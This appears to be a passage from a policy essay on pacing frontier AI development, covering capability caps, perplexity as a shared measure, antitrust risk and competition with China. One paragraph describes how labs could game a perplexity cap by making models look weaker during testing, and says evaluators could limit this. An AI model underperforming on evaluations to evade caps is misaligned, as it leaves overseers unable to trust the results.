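In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This is close to pacing along Fudenberg and Koh's safety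 threshold and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to judge where the threshold is.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, next proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

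Under a cap on capability, the leader would reach the cap first and lose its lead as the others caught up. The cap would also produce more release clusters, as several labs arrived at the same permitted level, and those clusters would reflect restraint rather than racing. A speed limit that bound everyone equally would instead preserve the leader's advantage. In early November Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model, so each company's preferred rule happened to suit its position. But a limit on AI improving itself would most constrain whichever lab has gone furthest in automating its research, and METR's autumn study suggests that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply.

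### Measuring the limit

A cap on capability needs a measure that every lab accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word of a text with $n$ words, its perplexity is

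$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little computation, applies to any language model and, unlike a set of exam questions, stays useful over time.

On 4 December, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a cap on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

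The first and third objections are closely related. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the cap could therefore keep improving its model with reinforcement learning, the method that produced reasoning models, and the shared measure would barely change.

Under a cap, labs would also want their models to look weak rather than strong, as they do on a leaderboard. A lab could, for instance, spread its model's probabilities a little more evenly during the test, which raises perplexity without making the model less useful. Outside evaluators could prevent the crudest tricks by running the test themselves on text they chose. They could do less about the first objection, which would apply to any single score to some degree.

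### Who gains from a rule

Critics of pacing have mostly attacked the people proposing it. In July the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei's concern had not made him delay the share sale.

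A leader gains if everyone freezes in place, so it is reasonable to suspect its motives. But a common rule can be useful even if its supporters have bad motives. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and they still pace when the risk is high enough. Self-interest is a better argument against letting the companies write the rule or judge their own compliance. Karpf made this point about the embedded evaluators, which Amodei had compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do.

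In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity decide how fast to develop frontier AI, instead of labs or national governments. That would answer the complaint about self-interest, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's strategy rather than its motives. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading lab's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them elsewhere. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that good practices can spread from a lab in second place, though less strongly. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's lead isn't worth the extra speed, since he thinks even its best practices are far from good enough. He agreed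 with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the assumption behind most of this debate, that coordination is extremely hard. She noted that four of the people caught up in the supposed arms race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. With so few people involved, an agreement looks less hopeless than the general theory of arms races suggests. But they may still not trust one another, and in the middle band, trust decides whether they race.

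### Antitrust

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argued that a joint pause could look like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

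Safety might not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damages it caused.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to condemn. If the labs sign a pact, the risk is high. A middle option is for each lab to make a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thought this easier to defend but not safe, because one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for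 cheating, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

The risk became real three months after Felstead's article, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

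The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies behaving alike isn't enough by itself, so neither similar speeches nor releases on the same day would prove a conspiracy. But OpenAI slowed down in the autumn, and any sign that it had coordinated this with the others would help the case. A lawsuit like this gives labs a reason to avoid the conversations that pacing requires.

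Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposed a general exemption and wanted a narrow, conditional mechanism. He wrote that the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Labs also wouldn't need to trust one another's promises under such a law, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

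### China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Gan's two papers together support this objection. The common rule that extends the period to 69 months assumes no foreign rival. With a follower six months behind, labs that put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research would lose the lead after about 13.6 months.

Some domestic rules could raise the global risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows development most near the end, when the models are strongest, and lets a less careful rival catch up at that stage, so the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

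Amodei proposes slowing down by less than the American lead and protecting that lead with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agreed that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued the other side on China all year, according to Parekh. In Gan's example, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods lengthens it to 14.9. On these assumptions, better security and less distillation would allow a longer pause than tighter chip controls would, though Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be.

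An agreement with China would allow more time than any of these measures. The White House has taken a small step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In Gan's example, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the global chance of catastrophe to 7%, but only if the danger ends once the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the other country continues with weaker safety research after the pause, the chance is 79%, almost the same as if both had raced from the start.
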